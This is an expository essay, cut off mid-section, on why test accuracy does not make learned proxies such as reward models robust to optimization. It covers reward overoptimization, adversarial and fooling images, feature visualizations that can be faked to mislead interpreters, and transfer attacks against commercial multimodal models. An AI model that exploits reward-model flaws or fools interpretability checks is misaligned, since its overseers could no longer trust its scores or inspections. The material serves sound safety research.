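# Why Good Average-Case Generalization Does Not Make a Learned Proxy Robust to Optimization

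## Learned proxies, test accuracy and optimization

Many machine learning systems stand in for human judgments that are slow, expensive or hard to write down as rules. A spam filter, for example, replaces a person reading mail. A model becomes a learned proxy when people train it to predict something they care about and some process, called the optimizer, then searches for inputs that it scores highly. The optimizer can be anything from a person trying variations by hand to the training procedure of another AI system. The true objective is what the proxy stands in for, such as the correct label of an image or the real quality of an answer.

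Developers normally check a proxy by measuring how often it is right on new examples. A proxy can score almost perfectly on this check and still be badly wrong on the inputs an optimizer finds. Image classifiers, for example, fail on pictures that differ from ordinary ones by less than a person can see. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much it matters for AI systems with learned objectives.

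### A reward model for summaries

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary of a Reddit post, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used such preferences to train a summarizer. They hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries, collected nearly 65,000 comparisons, and trained a model, called a reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. They made the reward model from an ordinary language model by adding an output that gives a single number for a given post and summary.

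Write $r(x,a)$ for the score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$. When a labeler prefers answer $a^+$ to answer $a^-$, the training penalty, or loss, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a^+)-r(x,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer: 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices more probable. Only gaps enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute amount of quality. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects.

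*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is unrealistic because people disagree with each other. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time on news articles, which it had never trained on, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the model preferred the original in 97.2% of cases.

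This is a good proxy by the usual standard, but it was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary with an edit that made it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while humans preferred it 76.4% of the time. A bias like this does little harm on a typical pair of summaries, but an optimizer that can write longer ones can exploit it repeatedly.

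### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model's weights don't change.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still being revised in November 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A language model in this role is called a policy. RLHF is now one of several training stages, which Lambert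 says also include fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results.

The method works at first. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy this way, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. With much heavier optimization the summaries got worse again, an effect researchers call overoptimization.

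To say how heavy the optimization is, one needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The usual choice is the KL divergence. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and an optimized policy $\pi$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one is calculated from answers the optimized policy writes. Each answer's probability under the optimized policy is divided by its probability under the initial policy, and the logarithm of that ratio is averaged over the answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero nats means the policy hasn't changed, and one nat means a typical answer has become about 2.7 times more likely.

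*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ for the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original policy. Choosing the better of two answers moves the policy by 0.2 nats, the best of 16 by 1.8, and the best of 1,000 by 5.9. The best of 60,000, the largest search in the paper, moves it by only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimization methods. Much of a policy's KL can come from changes that don't affect the reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior.

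RLHF systems commonly penalize the policy for this distance. In the summarization work, the full reward was the reward model's score minus a multiple of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for the summary. Stiennon and colleagues added this penalty to keep the policy's output varied and to stop it from producing summaries too different from those the reward model had seen in training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) instead limits the distance to K nats, and the policy maximizes proxy reward within that limit while the true reward stays unobserved. Both approaches assume that the proxy is reliable near its training data and less reliable further away.

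### Test error and robust error

Let $f$ be a trained model, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label, and $D$ the test distribution, meaning the source from which training and test examples both come, each drawn independently of the others. For the reward model, $x$ would be a post together with two summaries, $y$ the labeler's choice, and $f(x)$ the summary with the higher score. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define two kinds of error:

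$$\underbrace{\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]}_{\text{test error}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\exists\,x'\in B(x):\ f(x')\neq y\,\big]}_{\text{robust error}}$$

Test error is the probability that the model gets a random fresh example wrong, and test accuracy is one minus that. Nobody can compute either exactly without having all of $D$, but a held-out test set, a batch of examples not used in training, gives a good estimate. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives this by treating each fresh example, for a fixed model, as a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the test error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the share of wrong answers among $m$ tosses differs from the test error by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$.

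Gao and colleagues, for instance, set aside a tenth of their 100,000 comparisons for testing. With 10,000 independent examples, the measured accuracy has less than a 5% chance of being off by more than 1.4 percentage points. This bound holds for any model, whatever its size or inner workings, and the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of test examples.

All of this depends on fixing the model before drawing the test examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes a common way to break that condition. A team tries many models on one test set and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The choice of model then depends on the examples, and the model's measured error understates its true error, sometimes substantially. An optimizer creates the reverse dependence because it uses the model to choose the examples.

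Robust error allows for such a choice, within limits. $B(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of $x$, including $x$ itself, and the symbol $\exists$ means "there exists". Robust error is still an average over starting points from $D$, but the model fails on a starting point if any allowed version of it produces a wrong answer. Since $B(x)$ includes $x$, robust error can never be lower than test error, and the two are equal when $B(x)$ contains only $x$, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes.

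A classifier can have high average accuracy and no robust accuracy, which is the share of test examples it still gets right after the worst allowed change. Suppose every test image has a thousand allowed versions, and the classifier misclassifies exactly one of each thousand. Its accuracy on randomly chosen versions is 99.9%, but its robust accuracy is zero. Schmidt and colleagues observe that adversarial examples, inputs found by searching for the model's errors, are compatible with good ordinary generalization as long as their total probability under $D$ is small.

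Researchers mostly define which changes are allowed using a norm, which measures the size of a change as a single number. The max norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a change of 0.03 in the max norm and about 1.7 in the Euclidean norm. A norm-bounded adversary must keep the size of its change within a fixed limit, while an unrestricted adversary may submit any input it can produce. Best-of-n is closer to the unrestricted case, because no rule requires a summary to resemble an earlier one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the max norm as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and said that better notions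 of similarity were still needed.

### Searching for the worst input, and training on it

No one can check every image within a given distance, so attackers search using gradients. In training, the gradient gives the direction in which a small adjustment to each weight would lower the loss. Attackers apply the same calculation to the input. They hold the weights fixed, compute which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, change every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeat. This is called gradient ascent on the input. If a step takes the image outside the allowed set, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed point and continues. Text can't be changed in small numerical steps, which is one reason the usual optimizers against reward models are best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which need only the scores.

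Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit on the real figure, because an attack can miss bad inputs that exist. To find out how much their attack was missing, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and it reached very similar losses every time. They took this as a sign that gradient-based methods would seldom do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

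Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on the examples as they are. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

For each example, the procedure searches for the allowed version with the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that version. If the loss ends up small, no change inside $B(x)$ can do much harm, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $B(x)$.

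### Average and worst case in current language models

The best models of late 2026 show a clear gap between average and near-worst-case performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in a family share the same task but vary in names, word order or image layout.

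The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure estimated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The gap between two of the models grew from 6.6 points on single tries to 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

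Sixteen independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only about 61% of the time. The leading models beat that figure because their errors are concentrated in particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Among the twelve best models, most of the families with any failure had exactly one troublesome question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A small change in wording or layout that should not have mattered was often enough to cause the failure.

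This is a mild worst case. The harder count covers only sixteen answers to four prepared questions, whereas an optimizer may try thousands of inputs and use the results to choose the next ones. But the test is harder than everyday use in one way, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong. Single human raters got 91% of the original questions right, but people were not tested on the sixteen-answer version, so the 86% does not show that they are more consistent.

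### What a test score leaves open

Reward models raise the same issue in a form that matters more for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested whether choosing the more accurate reward model, as a developer naturally would, leads to better policies, with another reward model standing in for the true objective. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test set for reward models, correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policies. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted policy quality considerably better. A test score evidently carries some information about what happens under optimization, and how much depends on where the test examples came from. But even well-chosen test examples are drawn from a distribution, while an optimizer seeks out inputs with high scores. What can we infer from a good test score about the inputs an optimizer will choose?

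## What optimization finds in accurate image classifiers

Image classifiers are a convenient test case because anyone can look at the picture an optimizer produced and judge whether the label fits. The basic results date from 2013 and 2014, and researchers were still finding similar failures in commercial AI models in October 2026.

### The smallest change that flips a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know how little one has to change a picture to change its label. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output $l$:

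$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a realistic neural network, so the researchers minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the network assigned the wrong label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that optimization found small changes that caused misclassification for every image tried, on every network studied. One set of changes made AlexNet, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, label every photograph in a set it had classified correctly as an ostrich. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel value (root mean square), less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

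Random changes do far less harm than optimized ones. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One of their networks got 98.5% of the test digits right. Optimized changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the digits. They also report 51% accuracy under noise of size 1, which makes the digits hardly readable to a person. They concluded that the errors lie in low-probability "pockets" around ordinary images, and that random sampling would hardly ever hit these pockets.

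### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Now change every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Call this change $\eta$. The score becomes

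$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = w^\top x+\varepsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is now the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. However many pixels the picture has, no single one changes by more than $\varepsilon$. But the score moves by an amount proportional to $n$, as long as the weights don't shrink when pixels are added. Reversing all the signs moves the score down by the same amount.

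Suppose a grayscale picture has 100 by 100 pixels, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the score for "cat" is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps, always in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0005, but all 10,000 together lower it by 5, to −2, and the probability of "cat" falls to 12%. If the attacker had chosen each direction by coin flip, the changes would mostly have cancelled out. The score would typically have shifted by 0.0005 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.05, and the probability would have stayed at about 95%.

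A deep network isn't linear, but its gradient gives the best linear approximation around a given image. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the gradient as if it were a list of weights:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss and $\theta$ the network's weights. This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation and a single step, where the earlier attack needed a long search.

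For a simple linear model that tells 3s from 7s, the method finds the worst possible change exactly. The model had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on the altered ones. The changes were easy to see at the $\varepsilon$ used, 0.25, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel in MNIST starts out close to black or white. The added pattern has no obvious connection with 3s or 7s, though some researchers argue that such patterns carry real information about the label. A more powerful network, of a type with an error rate of about 1% on ordinary digits, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Training this type of network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%.

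Goodfellow and colleagues also disputed the idea that these errors lie in small pockets. They moved an image steadily along the method's direction and found wrong labels over a wide, unbroken range of $\varepsilon$. This fits with random noise being harmless, because a region of errors can be very wide and still lie in a direction that random changes almost never take.

The adding-up argument is right for linear models, and it shows that adversarial examples can exist without anything exotic. It is less certain how much of the argument carries over to deep networks, where it is at best a partial explanation. Many deep networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, with the slope changing at the borders. If linearity were the whole explanation, an image and its altered version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019)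 computed where the borders fall and found the two in different regions, with more borders along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

### Pictures of nothing

An adversarial example is a real photograph with small changes. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm that stores, for each of a classifier's categories, the image with the highest probability found so far. At each step, the algorithm picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image has a higher probability in any category than the image stored there, it replaces that image.

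In one version, the algorithm started from random noise and changed pixels independently. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated shapes. On a digit classifier, the pixel version took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that look like static but were labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence (the probability the classifier assigned to the label). On AlexNet, the pixel version reached a median confidence across categories of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, though 45 categories reached 99%. The patterned version reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs. Most of these patterned images are abstract designs that people would not recognize without the label. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99%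 confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable pictures, with some reason. On a website called Picbreeder, people had used the same kind of pattern-making network to breed images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and some of the results clearly look like objects. The comparison isn't controlled, since Picbreeder's users were free to follow whatever shape emerged, but it suggests that the image format didn't prevent recognizable pictures.

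The designs also share features with the objects they are labeled as. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A high score requires only features that set a category apart from the other 999, so the rest of the object can be missing. Many images repeat one such feature. Erasing some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little, so the repetition was raising the score, much as extra length did with the reward model for summaries.

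The high confidence is a mistake even though a classifier with 1,000 categories has no "none of these" option. Having to divide 100% of its probability among the categories explains why one comes out on top, but not why it gets 99%, when the classifier could spread the probability evenly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that high confidence on meaningless input is common even without a search. On 98% of 10,000 images of pure random noise, a digit classifier gave some digit a probability above 50%. They could train a network to make no such errors on random noise, but a single gradient step starting from the noise produced errors again.

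Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this happens because classifiers learn boundaries between categories. The region on the "lizard" side of every boundary can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of lizards, and the classifier may be highly confident deep inside that region, even far from any training image. A model that also estimated how probable an image is could discount such inputs, but at the time no such model could handle ImageNet, the collection of 1.3 million photographs on which AlexNet was trained. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that did model its inputs, and it misclassified 97.5% of their altered digits, so modeling the inputs isn't sufficient by itself.

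Nguyen and colleagues tried to make the classifiers robust by adding their "fooling images" to the training data under a separate label. This failed on digits, where evolution still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining, with fooling images making up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the pattern-making network, and images found by a different kind of search might not have that style.

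*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated these experiments and extended them to two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Its results suggest that AlexNet resisted the pixel version because the search was too short. With about 8,000 tries per category, the median confidence was 26%, close to the original figure, but it rose to 99.9% with 50,000 tries.

Gupta and colleagues also tried an even simpler search, which starts from a black picture, sets one randomly chosen color value of one pixel to a random level, and keeps the change if the confidence rises. After 50,000 tries per category, the median confidence was 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, and fewer than 4% of the pixels had changed. Retraining ResNet-50 with a fooling class reduced the confidence reached by pixel-by-pixel evolution from 79.5% to 2.6%. But the simpler search still reached 99.7% on a retrained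 ResNet-50 with three times as many tries.

### Asking a network what it responds to

Researchers also use the same kind of optimization constructively, to study the units in a network. A network contains many thousands of units, each of which computes a number from the image. Feature visualization generates a picture to try to show what makes a given unit respond strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes how to do this and what goes wrong.

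The first step is to choose a unit, which can be a detector inside the network or the score for a whole category. Gradient ascent then starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. Olah and colleagues typically ran it for 2,560 steps.

Without further measures, the resulting image is nearly useless. It is full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness jumps back and forth between neighboring pixels, and the unit responds strongly to them. If the optimization runs long enough, traces of what the unit detects in ordinary photographs also appear, but the noise obscures them. Part of the cause is that many networks shrink the image as it passes from layer to layer, and the operations that do this leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and colleagues say that they don't fully understand the rest, and that the patterns seem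 closely related to adversarial examples.

To get a meaningful picture, researchers restrict the search. They can penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the picture slightly at every step, though this also suppresses real edges. They can randomly shift the picture by a few pixels, rotate it by up to five degrees or rescale it slightly before each step, so that patterns that work only in one exact position lose their advantage. They can also describe the picture as a sum of waves, scaled so that fine detail changes more slowly than broad shapes. The strictest restriction short of using real photographs is to search only among the outputs of a separate image generator. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell which parts reflect the network and which come from the generator.

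None of these measures alters the network. The noise would still get a strong response if someone fed it in, and the restrictions only keep the optimizer away from it. They add information about what pictures normally look like, which the unit's response evidently lacks. The KL penalty in RLHF restrains a policy in a similar way. But a penalty on pixel differences contains no information about dogs, so when fur and eyes appear in a picture made with only such simple restrictions, they must come from something the network has learned. Without the restrictions, the optimizer missed this signal because stronger responses were available elsewhere.

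The noise problem persists. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still treats it as a central challenge, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) links it to the networks' lack of robustness. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses four techniques to suppress noise when visualizing the insides of diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

### How far to trust the pictures

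A picture that looks meaningful can still mislead about what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. They generated several different pictures for it, compared them with real photographs, and found that it responded mostly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs was of a spoon with a similar texture and color.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can fake its feature visualizations. They added a few units to a trained classifier, including a detector that distinguishes photographs from optimized pictures with 99.5% accuracy. In their example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualization produces a donut. Doing this to the entire last layer reduced the classifier's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

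Their other method needs no detector. Optimized pictures usually produce much stronger responses than any photograph, so the researchers added filters that output zero up to the strongest response seen on natural images and switch on above it. Optimizing for any of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, while accuracy didn't change. A network's behavior on extreme inputs can therefore be almost anything without affecting its test score.

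Few developers would rig a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one. They reasoned that if a visualization of "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same internal units as photographs of cats. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the typical match between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the match between photographs of different categories. The visualizations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. The optimizer had reached a high "cat" score through different internal activity than photographs of cats produce. The test covered one network and one visualization method, so other networks or methods might do better.

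Geirhos and colleagues support this with a theorem. Suppose someone knows exactly which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest responses, and how strong those responses are, and wants to predict the response to some other input. Always guessing the midpoint is wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any network there is another with the same extremes and very different responses to other inputs. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside real images.

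### Current multimodal models

The leading AI models of 2026 accept pictures along with text and answer in words rather than from a fixed list of labels. Their developers mostly keep the weights private, so outsiders can't compute gradients. Attackers instead optimize a picture against open models. They change a source picture slightly until the open models' internal representation of it resembles that of a chosen target picture, then show the result to the private model.

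In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this attack to make ten leading commercial models respond as if they had been shown the target 77.1% of the time on average. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 and 81.6% for Claude 4.6. The researchers didn't query any of these models while making the pictures. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably protect them and sometimes made the attack more effective.

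In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report attack success rates of 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They first asked the private model about partly covered versions of each picture to find which areas mattered most. When they used an open model for this step instead, the rates were only four to six percentage points lower. In one case, a changed picture of a duck led to descriptions of a rusty metal object in water.

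These percentages depend heavily on how success is defined and how the test is set up. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful when the description of the altered picture had a similarity of at least 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the description of the target. On GPT-5, 91% of the descriptions matched at least one of three keywords for the target, but only 22% matched all three. Both papers tried the same older attack on a Claude 4.6 model, and it succeeded 42.8% of the time in one and 9% in the other. Neither paper covers the newest models of late 2026.

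The changes are also larger than the ones that worked on AlexNet. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy allowed each pixel value to move by up to 16 of 255 steps. In the version that used an open model, the root mean square change was about 0.031, nearly five times Szegedy and colleagues' figure. Smaller changes worked less well. Some of the increase probably comes from attacking without access to the weights, so it doesn't measure how much models have improved since 2013.

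Open vision-language models differ widely in how easily altered images fool them. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attack aimed at one specific wrong answer succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when it could make larger changes, and about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision whatever the size of the change. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) counted any wrong answer as a success, and found that Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy on questions about images fell by about ten points and then leveled off as the changes grew. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poorly suited to it. Gupta and colleagues tested images generated from scratch only on classifiers, and a multimodal model, unlike a classifier, can answer that it sees random dots.

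## First view: test accuracy gives no guarantee at the points an optimizer selects

In the worst case, a good test score implies almost nothing about the inputs an optimizer will choose, because the average error can be low even if a few rare inputs have enormous errors. People who hold this view expect failures like those of image classifiers wherever a powerful optimizer is applied to a learned proxy. The mathematics shows that test accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy on the chosen inputs, but whether the proxy fails there depends on what its errors are like.

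### How an average hides a large error

Suppose a reward model scores answers from a language model, the starting policy. Let $e$ be the mean error, the average gap between the reward model's score and the true objective over these answers. If all of the error falls equally on a small set of answers, which the starting policy writes with probability $m$, the error on each answer in the set is $e/m$. With a mean error of 0.01 points and a set that comes up once in a million answers, the error on each is 10,000 points.

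A test on 10,000 random answers would almost certainly miss this, since it has only a 1% chance of including an answer from the set. But an optimizer that finds the set can move all its probability there, which raises the mean error of its answers to 10,000 points. The damage is smaller if scores have a limited range. If an answer can only be right or wrong, then at worst every answer the optimizer picks is wrong.

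The possible damage depends on how far the optimizer shifts probability. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and an optimized policy $\pi$, the density ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ is how many times more likely the optimized policy is to write answer $a$. Write $\Delta(a)$ for the size of the proxy's error on $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta(a)=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\,\Delta(a)\ \le\ \Big(\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big)\,e.$$

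The middle step multiplies and divides by $\pi_0(a)$, and the last step replaces every density ratio with the largest one. The mean error after optimization is therefore at most the largest density ratio times the mean error before. In the example above, the density ratio on the rare set is $1/m$ and the error there is $e/m$, which equals this bound. The mean error and the largest density ratio alone therefore cannot give a tighter bound. If the optimized policy can produce an output that the starting policy never would, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

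### Best-of-n and flawed answers

Best-of-n has a built-in limit because it can only return an answer that the starting policy has drawn. The chance that a given answer appears among n draws is at most n times its probability in a single draw, so the density ratio is at most n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution when no two answers have the same score:

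$$\pi^{(n)}(a)=F(a)^n-F^-(a)^n.$$

Here $F(a)$ is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula subtracts the chance that all $n$ draws score lower than $a$ from the chance that they all score no higher. The density ratio is close to $n$ for a rare answer at the very top of the ranking and, once $n$ is large, close to zero for answers in the lower half.

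With a mean error of 0.01 and n = 1,000, the bound is 10. If the error is a share of wrong answers, it can't exceed 1, so at this error rate the bound is useless once n reaches 100.

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all the others. Best-of-n then returns a flawed answer whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$. This probability is 9.6% at n = 10, 63% at n = 100 and 99.996% at n = 1,000. For n = 10, the bound of 10% is nearly exact. Yet only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed answer, so if the reward model ranks all other pairs correctly, its pairwise accuracy on a test is about 98%.

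When the flaw is rarer, it takes more samples for the problem to become common. If one answer in a million is flawed in this way, the best of 1,000 is flawed only 0.1% of the time, and the best of 60,000 about 6% of the time.

The KL divergence doesn't reflect any of this, because for the best of 1,000 it is at most 5.9 nats whether or not the top answers are flawed. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n gives only an upper bound on the divergence. For a model that gives only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

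Reinforcement learning has no limit like n. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal optimized policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's proxy score. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and two answers start out equally likely, an answer that scores one point higher becomes about 22,000 times more likely than the other.

One can also build the limit into the optimizer. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks possible actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of what the starting policy would do. The density ratio is then at most $1/q$. If $q$ is 1%, the mean error can grow at most 100-fold, however much computing power the agent has.

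### What no search method can guarantee

A cleverer way of using the proxy can help, but only up to a point. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed methods that can draw answers from a starting policy and score them with an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's error by its mean square, $\varepsilon^2$, over the starting policy's answers. They also use an average density ratio, called coverage, instead of the largest one:

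$$C=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]\le\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For best-of-n, coverage is at most n, so the error grows no faster than the square root of n. With a root mean square error of 0.1, the bound at n = 1,000 is about 3.2.

Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a better policy. One term in the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows as $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, because more draws are also more likely to include a bad answer with a high score. They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows at about this rate, so a tighter proof could not remove the growing term.

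They also proved that any method of this kind, even with unlimited computing power, will in some cases fall short of the better policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is now an upper bound on the better policy's coverage. If excellent answers are rare under the starting policy, $C$ is large, and no method is guaranteed to find them with this reward model.

Huang and colleagues designed a method whose guarantee reaches this limit up to a constant factor. The method penalizes coverage directly, so an answer's density ratio grows linearly with its proxy score above a cutoff, rather than exponentially as under a KL penalty. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws increases, but the ideal penalty strength depends on the reward model's error and the better policy's coverage, which developers usually don't know.

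### Why errors lie close to ordinary inputs

In spaces with many dimensions, geometry can force a model's rare errors to be near ordinary inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task where they knew the right answer for every input. The inputs were random points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and a network had to tell which sphere a point came from.

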